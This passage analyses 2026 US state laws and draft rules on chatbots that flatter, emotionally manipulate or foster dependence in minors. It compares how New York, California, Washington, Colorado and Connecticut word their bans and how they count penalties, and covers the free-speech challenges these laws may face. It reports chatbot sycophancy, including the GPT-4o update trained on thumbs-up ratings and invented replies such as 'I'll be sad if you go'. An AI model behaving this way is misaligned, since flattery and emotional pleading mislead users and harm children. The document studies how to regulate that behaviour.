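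The entry on opinions may affect more conversations than the one on flattery. If a young writer asks for feedback and the chatbot replies, "I think your ending is rushed," the reply is honest and useful but seems to violate New York's ban on outputs framed as personal opinions. Rewording it as "The ending is rushed" would probably avoid the violation. Auditors could apply this distinction fairly consistently, but it doesn't help them tell flattery from candor.

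New York's entry on emotional questions is harder to apply. For example, a girl might write that her dog has died and ask how to bury him, and the chatbot might explain and then ask how she is coping. Auditors may disagree about whether that question is part of a direct response to a message about a death or goes beyond it, since she asked only about the burial.

Another entry in the New York list could reduce flattery without mentioning it. A chatbot may not use information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that user profiles can make chatbots more sycophantic, and this rule would leave operators much less personal information to put in them. An auditor could check compliance by mentioning an invented illness on Monday and seeing whether the chatbot brings it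 up on Tuesday. California's milder approach requires operators to turn off memory of past conversations by default, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over.

California's wording on praise at least gives the auditor two things to compare, the praise and its context, but it doesn't define context. A nine-year-old who has struggled with writing and finishes a page may deserve more enthusiasm than a seventeen-year-old with a competent college essay. The context may also include whether the seventeen-year-old asked for encouragement.

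The enacted California law does not contain the words "sycophantic" or "manipulative". *A Victory for Children*, the California State Senate's press release about the bill's passage, describes the law as covering "emotionally manipulative outputs" that make children depend on the chatbot and cut them off from the people close to them. The law has an entry on reliance but none on isolation from friends. For isolation, a prosecutor would have to use the closest entries, which forbid discouraging a child from taking health or safety concerns to an appropriate adult or a professional, and encouraging a child to hide their use of the chatbot.

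### How New York broadened its ban on flattery

The first version of the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), dated January 27, 2026, treated flattery as one way of simulating companionship and covered only outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety".

The safety comparison made the ban much narrower. If a girl says she has eaten almost nothing for three days and feels wonderful, a chatbot that congratulates her on her discipline puts flattery above her safety. Calling her ordinary short story a masterpiece doesn't, because nothing about the story endangers her. Auditors would probably have agreed fairly often about cases like the first, since doctors have guidelines on eating disorders and no comparable guidelines exist for short stories.

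The second version, New York State Senate's *S. 9051-A* (2026), dropped the comparison and made flattery a separate entry. A chatbot could now violate the ban without simulating companionship or endangering anyone.

Neither version includes a reason for the change. Plausibly, the safety comparison was removed because it added little. The first draft already had separate entries forbidding outputs that endorse or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, and these would have covered many cases where flattery endangers a child. Without the comparison, the flattery entry covers cases the other entries don't, but auditors lose its most definite test.

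The second version also dropped a ban on describing the chatbot with personal pronouns, "including but not limited to" the words "I", "my" and "me". This would have been the easiest behavioral rule in the bill to audit, because a short program could have found nearly every violation. But the ban would also have forbidden "I can't open that file", which is not flattering and is unlikely to convince a child that the chatbot is alive.

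New York kept the entries that cover what the pronoun might suggest, such as that the chatbot is human, is alive or has human emotions. A legislature that considers only whether auditors agree can end up banning a word because it is easy to count. New York's rule seems better for children, although auditors will agree less often on whether a chatbot has broken it.

### Why California gave up its definition of sycophancy

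For much of 2026, California's bill defined sycophancy, which neither Washington nor New York attempted. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), an April analysis of a parallel bill, explains the definition. An output was "sycophantic" if it validated something the user liked or wanted and its main purpose or effect was to optimize engagement. Only "excessively sycophantic" outputs were forbidden, meaning those that were also likely to substantially impair or subvert the user's "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice".

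The drafters took the second part from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which defines a dark pattern as a user interface designed or manipulated with that effect. The test works well for interfaces. If a website hides its "decline" button, an investigator can show people a version with a visible button and count how many more decline.

The definition of "excessively sycophantic" is much harder to apply to a compliment. If a chatbot tells a student that his mediocre essay is brilliant, an auditor would first have to show that such praise mainly serves to optimize engagement or mainly has that effect, probably by comparing how long students use a flattering and a candid version of the model. The auditor would then need evidence that the praise is likely to impair students' choices, for example because they hand in essays they would otherwise have revised. The company could run experiments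 to test both points, but an outside auditor who has only transcripts could not.

One advantage of the definition was that it was meant to separate harmful validation from ordinary kindness. For example, a chatbot that enthusiastically agrees with a child about the best ice cream flavor validates a preference but hardly impairs the child's autonomy.

Industry groups attacked the bill's wording from the start. California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter of April 14 signed by several trade associations, complained that many of the restrictions on outputs "lack clear standards". For example, the groups thought the ban on diagnosing a child might cover general wellness suggestions, and the ban on discouraging breaks might cover simply keeping a conversation going. The letter did not mention sycophancy, but American Innovators Network, which represents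 startups, objected that the ban on excessive sycophancy was too vague to comply with.

By July, the coalition led by the Chamber had a more specific complaint, that the word "sycophantic" was pejorative and its definition subjective and hard to implement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The coalition asked legislators to consider prohibiting "specific, identifiable conduct" instead. The committee's staff suggested that the bill's author might clarify the definition.

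Child-safety advocates had a different reason for wanting more behaviors on the list. They thought the existing wording missed the most worrying ones. In April, Children Now asked for provisions on chatbots' ability to appear "friendly or romantic", and the Children's Advocacy Institute wanted the bill to address chatbots that persuade children they are trusted friends. By July, the institute and Parent Collective had asked California to borrow from New York's bill. CFT, a teachers' union, wanted a ban on programming chatbots to simulate emotional intimacy, affection or friendship. The staff suggested aligning the bill with New York's to address these requests.

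The definition was still in the bill after the July hearing, but legislators removed it in August. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records amendments on August 17 and August 28, and CalMatters (2026) shows what each version changed. The first set of amendments deleted both definitions and replaced "excessively sycophantic" with six entries, covering romantic interest, special relationships, reliance for emotional support, emotional attachment, disproportionate praise and help with evading parental controls.

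This gave industry a list of behaviors and advocates several entries on simulated intimacy, which was some of what each had asked for. But the coalition's complaint about subjectivity applies almost as well to "disproportionate to the context" as it did to the old definition. The improvement is that an auditor may now need only a transcript and some knowledge of the child's situation, whereas the old test required proof about engagement and autonomy.

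The August 28 amendments softened the list. Legislators removed the entry on "expressing an emotional attachment to the child" and added "capable of emotion" to the things a chatbot may not claim to be. The earlier text also covered any claim to a special or unique relationship with the child, but the enacted text covers only a claim to understand the child because of such a relationship. "We have something special" therefore no longer seems to fit unless the chatbot adds that this is why it understands the child so well. A California State Senate release quotes Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, one of the bill's authors, as saying that they had negotiated with stakeholders for months, but it doesn't explain individual changes.

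The enacted law also dropped a requirement from the August 17 version that could matter for flattery. Operators would have had to stop children, by default, from entering standing instructions for the chatbot, including personal preferences. Without that requirement, a child might tell the chatbot to be wildly enthusiastic about everything. The law doesn't settle whether the operator could then defend the resulting praise as proportionate because the child asked for it.

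California kept a definition of "dark pattern" as a design choice with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice", but the law forbids dark patterns only in the interfaces for the features and controls it requires. An operator would break this rule by hiding a parent's time-limit setting under six menus, but not by training a chatbot to flatter. The attorneys general who wrote to AI companies in December 2025 had called sycophantic outputs dark patterns. California's legislature worked with the concept of dark patterns for months and then chose not to apply it to outputs.

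### Agreement without praise

California's change of wording also excluded much of what researchers call sycophancy. Suppose a fifteen-year-old says she is cutting off her best friend for forgetting her birthday, and the chatbot answers, "You're completely right. She doesn't deserve another chance." The reply validates an unwise decision but contains little or no praise.

Under California's old definition, a prosecutor with enough evidence about engagement and autonomy could have argued that the reply was excessively sycophantic. Under the enacted law, the prosecutor would have to argue that it was "praise or flattery", which would be hard to do. Washington's entry mentions only praise. New York's bill probably covers the reply, because "sycophancy" ordinarily includes agreeing with people to please them.

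The gap is awkward because much of the evidence before California's legislators concerned validation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited research by Stanford computer scientists that found AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than crowdsourced human answers did. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. A chatbot could have these effects on the fifteen-year-old without complimenting her.

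Legislators could have added agreeing with the child to the list of forbidden behaviors, but auditors would then have had to decide whether the child was right. The auditors would often have disagreed with each other about a quarrel between friends.

### Three invented outputs

Three short outputs show how much the choice of words matters. In each case, the operator knows the user is a child. An output is "forbidden" if it fits the text's description of banned conduct, though the operator's liability can also depend on the precautions taken.

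In the first exchange, a thirteen-year-old writes that classmates have been bullying him, and the chatbot replies, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." In the second, a fifteen-year-old pastes in a mediocre history essay and asks what is wrong with it. The chatbot answers, "This is brilliant. Don't change a word." In the third, a twelve-year-old says she has to go to bed, and the chatbot says, "I'll be sad if you go."

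| Text | "I'm proud of you for telling me that" | "This is brilliant. Don't change a word" | "I'll be sad if you go" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington HB 2225 | Probably allowed, since the praise is mild | Uncertain without evidence of what the praise was designed to do | Forbidden by name |
| New York, first draft | Forbidden as a suggestion of human emotion | Probably allowed, since nobody's safety is at stake | Forbidden |
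| New York S. 9051-B | Forbidden as a suggestion of human emotion | Forbidden as flattery | Forbidden |
| California, June draft | Probably allowed | Uncertain without evidence about engagement and autonomy | Probably forbidden as discouraging a break |
| California, August 17 draft | Probably allowed as support for a bullied child | Forbidden as disproportionate praise | Forbidden as emotional attachment |
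| California SB 1119, as enacted | Uncertain | Forbidden as disproportionate praise | Probably forbidden as a claim of emotion |

The texts differ most on whether a chatbot may say "I'm proud of you." Many adults would say it to a bullied child, and it may encourage him to keep talking about the problem. New York's bill forbids it because pride is a human emotion, and perhaps also because it implies a personal relationship or an authority role. The chatbot could still say that telling someone was a sensible step and suggest talking to a teacher.

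In California, whether "I'm proud" is forbidden depends on whether it amounts to "claiming" to be capable of emotion. Read literally, it does, but so does "I'm happy to help", which chatbots say constantly and hardly anyone takes as a report of happiness. Auditors might disagree about whether to pass both sentences as figures of speech or fail them.

The August 17 draft allowed chatbots to give children "information or support" about bullying, abuse and other dangers, and a sympathetic sentence seems to qualify as support. In a late change, legislators replaced "support" with "resources", according to CalMatters. A helpline number is clearly a resource, but "I'm proud of you" probably isn't, so an operator can no longer rely on the exception to cover it.

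The essay is the simplest test of the entries on praise, but the result still depends on the chatbot's wording and whether it mentions weaknesses. California and New York both forbid calling a mediocre essay "brilliant", which is plainly out of proportion, especially when the student has asked what is wrong with it. If the chatbot had said "Good work, this is a solid essay" and then listed two weaknesses, both auditors would probably pass the response. If it had said "Great job, this is really strong" and listed none, the auditors might well disagree with each other.

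In Washington, an investigator who finds the praise excessive must also show that it was designed to foster attachment or prolong use. Internal records like those in the FTC's Amazon case could prove this. A company that trained on thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would say it was trying to satisfy users, not create attachment. It would also point out that a student asking about a history essay isn't in an emotional relationship with the chatbot.

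"I'll be sad if you go" is the easiest output to judge. Washington's bill describes it almost exactly, and New York's covers it both as a suggestion of human emotion and as an emotional appeal. Whether California's enacted law covers it is slightly less certain because legislators removed the entry on emotional attachment. But the statement still claims a capacity for emotion, and at bedtime it could also count as discouraging a break.

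Washington's entry on simulated distress is narrow, however. It doesn't apply if the chatbot greets the girl the next afternoon with "I was lonely all day without you", because she hasn't just said she is leaving. A prosecutor could rely on the general words about manipulative techniques, since the eight examples are not exhaustive, but would lose the precision that made the entry attractive. New York's broader wording clearly covers the greeting.

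### An advocacy group's bill and China's rules

New York's bill is partly modeled on AB 1064, a 2025 California bill sponsored by the advocacy group Common Sense Media. AB 1064 would have barred operators from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviors, including putting validation of a user's beliefs, preferences or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety.

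The reference to factual accuracy is useful because it provides a baseline that all three 2026 texts lack. If a child insists that vaping is harmless and the chatbot agrees, an auditor can compare the answer with the medical evidence. The wording also covers agreement without praise. It would not have helped much with the short story or the quarrel between friends, where there are few facts to check and safety is rarely at stake.

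The bill's weakness was the phrase "foreseeably capable", because a language model that almost never validates a false belief is still capable of doing so. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, warning that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on children's use of these products, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The accuracy test didn't cause that problem and could have worked with a less demanding duty, but California's 2026 bill defined sycophancy by engagement instead.

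Before China issued final rules on human-like interactive AI services, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in December 2025 that covered adults as well as children. The draft prohibited emotional manipulation that damages users' mental health and "emotional traps" that lead them into unreasonable decisions. It also barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence.

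These prohibitions are at least as hard to apply consistently as the American ones. An auditor would need internal documents to establish a design goal, and few companies are likely to document a goal of controlling people's psychology.

The draft's rule on leaving a conversation was much more precise. A provider of emotional companionship had to offer an easy way to leave and could not obstruct users from doing so. When a user asked to exit, by pressing a button or typing a keyword, the service had to stop promptly. If the twelve-year-old typed the exit keyword at bedtime, the chatbot should have stopped replying, so an auditor wouldn't need to decide whether "I'll be sad if you go" claims an emotion or discourages a break.

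## Which products and users are covered, and how much care is owed

An output that matches one of these lists breaks the law only if the statute covers the chatbot that produced it and the user who read it. Under some statutes, the enforcer must also show that the operator took too little care. Suppose again that a chatbot tells a twelve-year-old "I'll be sad if you go" at bedtime. An attorney general might have a clear case in one state but no case in another, depending on which app the child uses, what its operator knows about her age, and what the operator did to prevent such replies.

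### From companion apps to every chatbot

The earliest of these laws define the covered product by its relationship with the user. New York's 2025 law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship by remembering past sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and continuing to discuss personal matters. California's 2025 law, SB 243, covers chatbots with humanlike features that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* summarizes both definitions as a simulated relationship that continues because the system asks for details and remembers them.

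An operator may be able to escape a definition like New York's by removing one feature. If a companion app never asks unprompted questions about feelings, its operator could argue that the 2025 law doesn't cover it, even if the app sends users pleas to stay. California's definition is harder to escape and may be broader than it looks, because it depends on what a chatbot can do. ChatGPT can remember its users and will discuss a breakup for hours, so it arguably meets the definition even though OpenAI offers it as a general assistant.

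New York's S. 9051-B removes most of this doubt. The New York State Senate text covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", which describes ChatGPT as well as any companion app. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) finds similarly broad wording in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, whose laws cover bots that simulate human conversation. Under all of these state laws, according to IAPP's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, the organization that offers the bot to the public is responsible for it, whichever company built the underlying model. A startup that builds a homework helper on OpenAI's model would therefore be responsible for flattery that OpenAI trained into the model.

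The best-documented cases support a broad definition. The GPT-4o update and the Raines' lawsuit both concern ChatGPT, and a law limited to products sold as companions might not have covered either. But a broad definition also applies strict rules written for companions to very different conversations. New York's ban on personal opinions, for example, would cover a general assistant that tells a sixteen-year-old which of two ways to fix her code it prefers.

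Exemptions are supposed to limit this burden. New York exempts chatbots that operators provide solely for customer service, research, technical assistance or efficiency improvements, but generally only if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics. A flight-booking assistant built on a large language model may well answer a question about a breakup unless its operator blocks such questions, and answering would lose it the exemption. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) points out that chatbots often serve several purposes at once, which makes exemptions based on purpose hard to interpret. Auditors can at least test New York's condition by asking the booking assistant questions unrelated to flights and checking whether it answers them.

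Colorado may make sycophancy part of the test for whether its Chatbot Safety Act covers a service. Two exemptions in the Act refer to whether a service is "designed to simulate emotional companionship". To decide this, the August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have the department consider whether the service's training and deployment "prioritized, promoted, or failed to address sycophantic behavior". An operator could therefore lose an exemption partly because it never dealt with sycophancy, and two auditors who disagree about whether a chatbot is sycophantic could disagree about whether the law covers it. Other factors are easier to check, such as whether users can name the chatbot and whether it recalls past conversations, but many general assistants have both features.

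### The industry's part in writing the exemptions

Technology companies have helped draft some of this legislation. In *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in September that companies were trying to write state safety rules that would exempt some of their key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes a group of similar state bills, all of which, except Georgia's, include a carve-out for web applications that could exempt companies like Meta and Google. The bills also limit lawsuits by victims, and the most restrictive let only the attorney general enforce them.

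A carve-out of this kind could treat identical outputs differently. The law might apply if a fifteen-year-old pastes her history essay into a standalone chatbot and it replies that the essay is brilliant. But if the same model gives her the same answer inside a search page or a social network, the operator could argue that the chatbot is only a feature of an exempt application, even though the risk to her is the same.

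The industry argues that the law's coverage should match the risk. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, told Colorado that the Chatbot Safety Act mainly addresses companion-style services marketed to consumers. It asked the state to exclude "general-purpose productivity and enterprise tools", customer-service functions, and coding or technical assistants. This is reasonable for a tool that only writes code. But OpenAI could plausibly describe ChatGPT as a general-purpose productivity tool, and an exemption that broad would exclude the product involved in most of the cases that led to these laws.

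### What the operator must know about age

The lists in Washington, New York and California protect only minors, so they don't cover a widower whose companion chatbot begs him to stay. State chatbot laws mostly give adults a notice that they are talking to an AI and a referral to help if they mention suicide. Whether flattery or pleading is unlawful therefore depends on the user's age, and legislatures have set very different rules for how much an operator must find out about that age.

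A law that requires actual knowledge that a user is a minor gives the operator a reason not to find out. If a fifteen-year-old never gives her age but regularly asks for help with tenth-grade chemistry, the operator can say it didn't know she was a minor. Tobey and colleagues find that most of the laws also cover operators that have reason to know, and months of tenth-grade homework questions would give an operator reason to know. Colorado and Georgia go further and require commercially reasonable methods of estimating age, although Georgia limits the duty to cases where it is proportionate to the risk of access to sexually explicit features.

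New York's S. 9051-B, by contrast, requires operators to treat a user of unknown age as a minor from her first message. Although its definition of a "covered minor" requires actual knowledge, an operator may provide the listed features only if the user isn't a covered minor and the operator has used an approved method to determine this. A user's word is enough to establish that she is under 18, but not that she is an adult. Until the state's regulations on age checks take effect, operators must offer more than one method, including at least one that either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

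This rule protects the chemistry student best, and it is fairly easy to audit because an auditor can check whether the operator has a record of an age check. The burden falls on adults, since a forty-year-old who refuses the check would get a chatbot that cannot offer opinions or remember his health problems from one session to the next.

Colorado's draft requires more than its phrase "commercially reasonable" suggests. Operators could not treat someone as an adult based on an inconclusive age estimate, and they would have to reassess their estimates as new signals appeared. In deciding whether an operator willfully ignored evidence that a user was a minor, the state would consider whether the operator acted on signs such as "recurring discussion of grade-level and high-school situations". Operators would also have to report to the state how many minors they had mistaken for adults and how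 many adults for minors.

### Barring minors from companions

Some lawmakers would rather keep minors away from companion chatbots than regulate what the chatbots tell them. The federal GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require companies to verify users' ages and forbid them to provide AI companions to minors. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. By late August, the House had passed another bill, the KIDS Act, and committees had approved the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act, according to *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026).

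A large advantage of banning access is that nobody enforcing the ban has to decide whether praise was excessive. An auditor checks whether the product is a companion and whether the user is a minor. But the definition of a companion then matters much more, because it determines whether a teenager can use the product at all. A narrow definition would still let her confide in a general assistant that flatters her just as much, while a broad one could cut her off from a chatbot tutor. A ban would also remove chatbots that help some lonely teenagers, including any carefully designed not to manipulate them.

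### Four designs for the duty of care

Once a law covers the product and the user, it has to say how hard the operator must try. The table compares four designs.

| Design | Example | What the enforcer must prove | What the operator should document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban | New York S. 9051-B | A feature that produced a listed output at any point, for a user not shown to be an adult | Age checks, and the removal of features that produce listed outputs |
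| Reasonable measures | Washington HB 2225 and California SB 1119 | Precautions that fell short of reasonable, usually with bad outputs as evidence | Tests, the failures they found, and the fixes |
| Foreseeable capability | Connecticut SB 5 and California's vetoed AB 1064 | That the operator offered minors a chatbot that could foreseeably cause the listed harm | Evidence that the chatbot cannot do so |
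| Assessing and reducing risk | The risk assessments in California SB 1119 | A missing or inadequate assessment, or a failure to act on it | The assessment, the chosen safeguards and their results |

Violations are easiest to prove under New York's bill. It covers features that generate a listed output "at any point" during an interaction, so one transcript and the absence of an age check could be enough. Thorough testing would not be a defense, though it might persuade a court to impose a smaller penalty. The operator's best argument is that the bill forbids "design features", and one stray sentence among millions is not a design feature. The attorney general would answer that the feature is the model's ability to generate free text, and that "at any point" was meant to cover rare outputs.

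Supporters of an absolute ban can point to strict product liability, which gives manufacturers a constant reason to improve. But under an absolute ban, every large operator would probably be in breach every day. The attorney general would have to choose whom to sue, and operators would have to guess what failure rate the office would overlook.

Washington's legislature moved away from this design. An earlier draft of HB 2225 banned manipulative engagement techniques outright, but the final version requires reasonable measures to prevent them. As under the EU's ban, an operator whose chatbot still pleaded occasionally would benefit from having tested for pleading and trained against it. The enforcer has to prove more, because a bad transcript shows that a safeguard failed but not that it was unreasonable. Auditors may also disagree about what counts as reasonable, but they would at least be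 judging a testing program, which they can compare to some extent with industry practice, and not only the tone of a sentence.

Connecticut's standard instead depends on what the chatbot could do. Tobey and colleagues explain that the state forbids offering a companion bot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" specified harmful interactions, and that its list of interactions is broader than other states'. Without having to find a child who had been harmed, investigators could pose as a fourteen-year-old, obtain a forbidden reply and argue that the operator should have foreseen it. After the GPT-4o update, few operators could credibly claim never to have considered sycophancy.

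The strictness of Connecticut's standard depends almost entirely on the word "capable", which has the same weakness as "foreseeably capable" in AB 1064. Read literally, it would keep most chatbots away from minors. A Connecticut court could avoid this by reading "capable" to mean that the bot does something readily in ordinary use. Until a court decides, a cautious lawyer might advise operators to limit internal testing, because each test that produces a forbidden reply is also evidence that the reply was foreseeable.

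A duty to assess and reduce risk avoids that incentive because an operator that doesn't test breaks the law. California now requires documented risk assessments and a published child safety policy, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*. An enforcer could act before any child was hurt, and could easily prove that an assessment was missing. But an operator can write a thorough assessment of a flattering chatbot and change very little, so this duty works better alongside a duty to take reasonable measures, as in California.

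### What counts as one violation

S. 9051-B sets a maximum penalty of $25,000 per violation but doesn't say what counts as a single violation. There are at least five ways to count, and the maximum total penalty depends on which is used. Suppose an operator's chatbot sends 500,000 minors 20 messages each per day, or 10 million messages in total, and one message in 100,000 contains a forbidden output. (Estimating that rate is a separate problem.) The chatbot then produces 100 forbidden outputs a day, or 36,500 a year.

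| What counts as one violation | Violations in a year | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The unsafe feature itself | 1 | $25,000 |
| Each day on which a forbidden output occurs | 365 | About $9.1 million |
| Each minor who receives a forbidden output | About 35,200 | About $880 million |
| Each forbidden output | 36,500 | About $913 million |
| Each minor to whom the operator provides the feature | 500,000 | $12.5 billion |

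The 35,200 figure assumes that the outputs are spread randomly across users, so a few minors receive more than one. If the chatbot pleaded only with its 2,000 most attached users, counting by recipient would give a maximum of $50 million, even though the harm to those users might be much worse.

The text of S. 9051-B supports more than one of these answers. The bill makes it unlawful "to provide unsafe AI companion features to a covered user", which suggests counting features or users. An attorney general could instead count outputs, arguing that the operator provides the feature again with each one. A single sentence can also match two entries on New York's list, as "I'm proud of you" may, which could double the total. A court could impose far less than the maximum, but the maximum affects what an operator will pay to settle.

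Other legislatures have been more specific. New York's 2025 law sets its penalty per day, and the June draft of California's SB 1119 set its penalties per child. The version of Colorado's bill that the House passed in April 2026 set a penalty of $5,000 per violation and treated each output as a separate violation, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Colorado HB26 1263 Conversational AI 2026* (2026). Under that version, the operator in the example would face up to $182.5 million a year.

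How violations are counted also determines whether an operator saves money by improving its product. If each bad output is a violation, halving the failure rate halves the maximum penalty. If the feature counts as a single violation, the operator risks $25,000, which is probably less than the cost of fixing the problem. If every minor with access counts, the operator gains nothing from reducing 100 bad outputs a day to one. Counting bad outputs, or the minors who receive them, therefore seems best for encouraging care, provided a court can keep the total penalty proportionate.

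But counting outputs makes disagreement between auditors very expensive. Suppose one auditor reads "flattery" narrowly and finds 100 forbidden outputs a day, while another reads it more broadly and finds 300. The maximum penalty for the same year of conversations rises from $913 million to about $2.7 billion.

The operator also could not realistically reduce the count to zero. If each message independently carries the same small risk, the operator would need a failure rate of about one in 5.3 billion messages to have an even chance of going a year without a forbidden output. That is more than 50,000 times lower than the rate in the example. A legislature that wants an absolute ban could still make it workable by setting a tolerated rate or capping the total penalty.

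### Colorado's proposed rules

Colorado has done the most to explain what reasonable care involves. Its Chatbot Safety Act requires "reasonable measures" against responses that simulate emotional dependence and "technically feasible measures" against sexual content for minors. The act didn't require the attorney general to write rules, but he decided that operators needed clearer obligations, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. His office proposed the rules on August 11, 2026.

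To judge whether measures against emotional dependence are reasonable, the Colorado Department of Law would look at whether the operator periodically tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors. The draft names six things to test for:

- suggesting that the chatbot is human
- claiming to be in a romantic relationship between a minor and an adult
- encouraging a minor to withdraw from parents or other trusted adults
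- encouraging secrecy
- presenting the chatbot as the child's primary relationship or as uniquely able to understand the child
- using loneliness, abandonment, guilt or distress to keep the child talking

The department would also consider whether the safeguards still worked after model updates, whether the operator monitored conversations and acted on user reports, and whether it promptly fixed the problems it found. These factors would favor operators that look for problems, unlike a literal reading of Connecticut's law. Two auditors should usually agree on whether an operator tested for expressions of loneliness and repeated the test after an update. They could disagree about whether it tested enough, because the draft doesn't specify a number of scenarios or an acceptable failure rate. The six items don't include excessive praise, so sycophancy matters more to whether Colorado's law applies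 than to what an operator must prevent once it applies.

Colorado's factors for "technically feasible" are stricter than the phrase suggests. If the operator's preferred safeguard is unavailable, the department would ask whether another measure could meaningfully reduce the risk, including "choosing not to deploy" the service. A strict reading would bring Colorado close to Connecticut's position on sexual content, because withdrawing a chatbot is always technically feasible.

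The state would learn much less from annual reports about emotional manipulation than about sexual content. Operators would have to count the reported and detected instances in which minors encountered sexual material, and give the average time they took to resolve reports. For emotional dependence, they would only have to describe their methods in general terms. The August draft also has a timing error, since the first report is due by July 1, 2027 but must cover all of 2027.

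Parents' groups think the underlying law is too weak. Wilson (2026), in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*, reports that parents object to "reasonable" and "technically feasible" because the terms leave too much up to the technology companies. The draft rules partly address this objection by letting the state judge a company's testing against a published list of factors to consider, but that is still much looser than a list of required tests. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in asking for stronger rules.

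The rules do not appear to be final. The department issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26, and both the act and the rules are due to take effect on January 1, 2027. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date their obligations begin. The department had offered only a statement that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies came into compliance. Crenshaw objects that the statement doesn't bind the attorney general's office and that nobody has defined the phrase. The statement could also disappoint parents, because a company that took no reasonable measures might still not be an enforcement priority if its chatbot learned to plead without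 anyone intending it.

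## Free speech, vagueness and federal preemption

An attorney general who proves that a chatbot flattered a child can still lose the case if the law is invalid. Operators can argue that a state ban on flattery restricts free speech, that it is too vague for anyone to tell what it forbids, or that federal law overrides it. No court appears to have ruled on these arguments, because none of the bans is in force yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S. 9051-B only on October 28, 2026.

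### Whether a chatbot's output is speech, and whose

The best-known ruling came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death. Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the company compared its AI characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games, which the Supreme Court treats as protected expression. Conway refused to dismiss the case on May 21, 2025. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech," and she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech.

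The judge also didn't hold that the chatbot's output wasn't speech. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman points to the words "at this stage" in the judge's section heading. According to an Associated Press report published by the Free Speech Center, she let the company invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Her order doesn't bind other judges, and the case settled in January 2026 before an appeals court could take up the question.

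Free-speech advocates think Conway was wrong. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) calls her approach "unduly narrow and dismissive," and Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech, not conduct. They fear that if AI output were treated as merely a product, the government could dictate its political content. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes a warning that a state could then limit chatbots to outputs that recognize only two genders. This concern seems justified whether or not a chatbot has rights of its own.

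A harder question is whose speech a chatbot's output is. Conway relied on Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which suggested that a company's claim to expression may weaken if it leaves the choice of content to an AI. FIRE says Conway misapplied the concurrence. If Conway was right, a company whose chatbot flatters by accident has a weaker claim than one that deliberately builds an adoring companion. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-4o's flattery as an unintended result of training, so it could hardly defend that flattery as its message.

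Users' right to receive speech avoids this problem, because people can want to read words that nobody meant. It is probably the operator's safest argument. A state would answer that a student who asked for criticism and got flattery did not receive what she wanted.

The next ruling may come from the lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow has told a federal court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct. The court appears not to have ruled on her argument by early December. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* predicts that First Amendment protection for chatbot output would defeat most injury claims unless the plaintiff could prove unlawful incitement to violence.

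### How closely a court would examine a ban on flattery

If the output is speech, the court next asks whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its topic or message. A content-based law faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, under which it must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. A law that regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally is even easier to defend.

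A ban on flattery looks content-based because an enforcer must read the message to decide whether it praises the user too much. New York calls flattery an "unsafe" feature, but that label is unlikely to help. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a decision of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, Judge Milan Smith repeats the Supreme Court's rule that even laws defining speech by its "function or purpose" face strict scrutiny.

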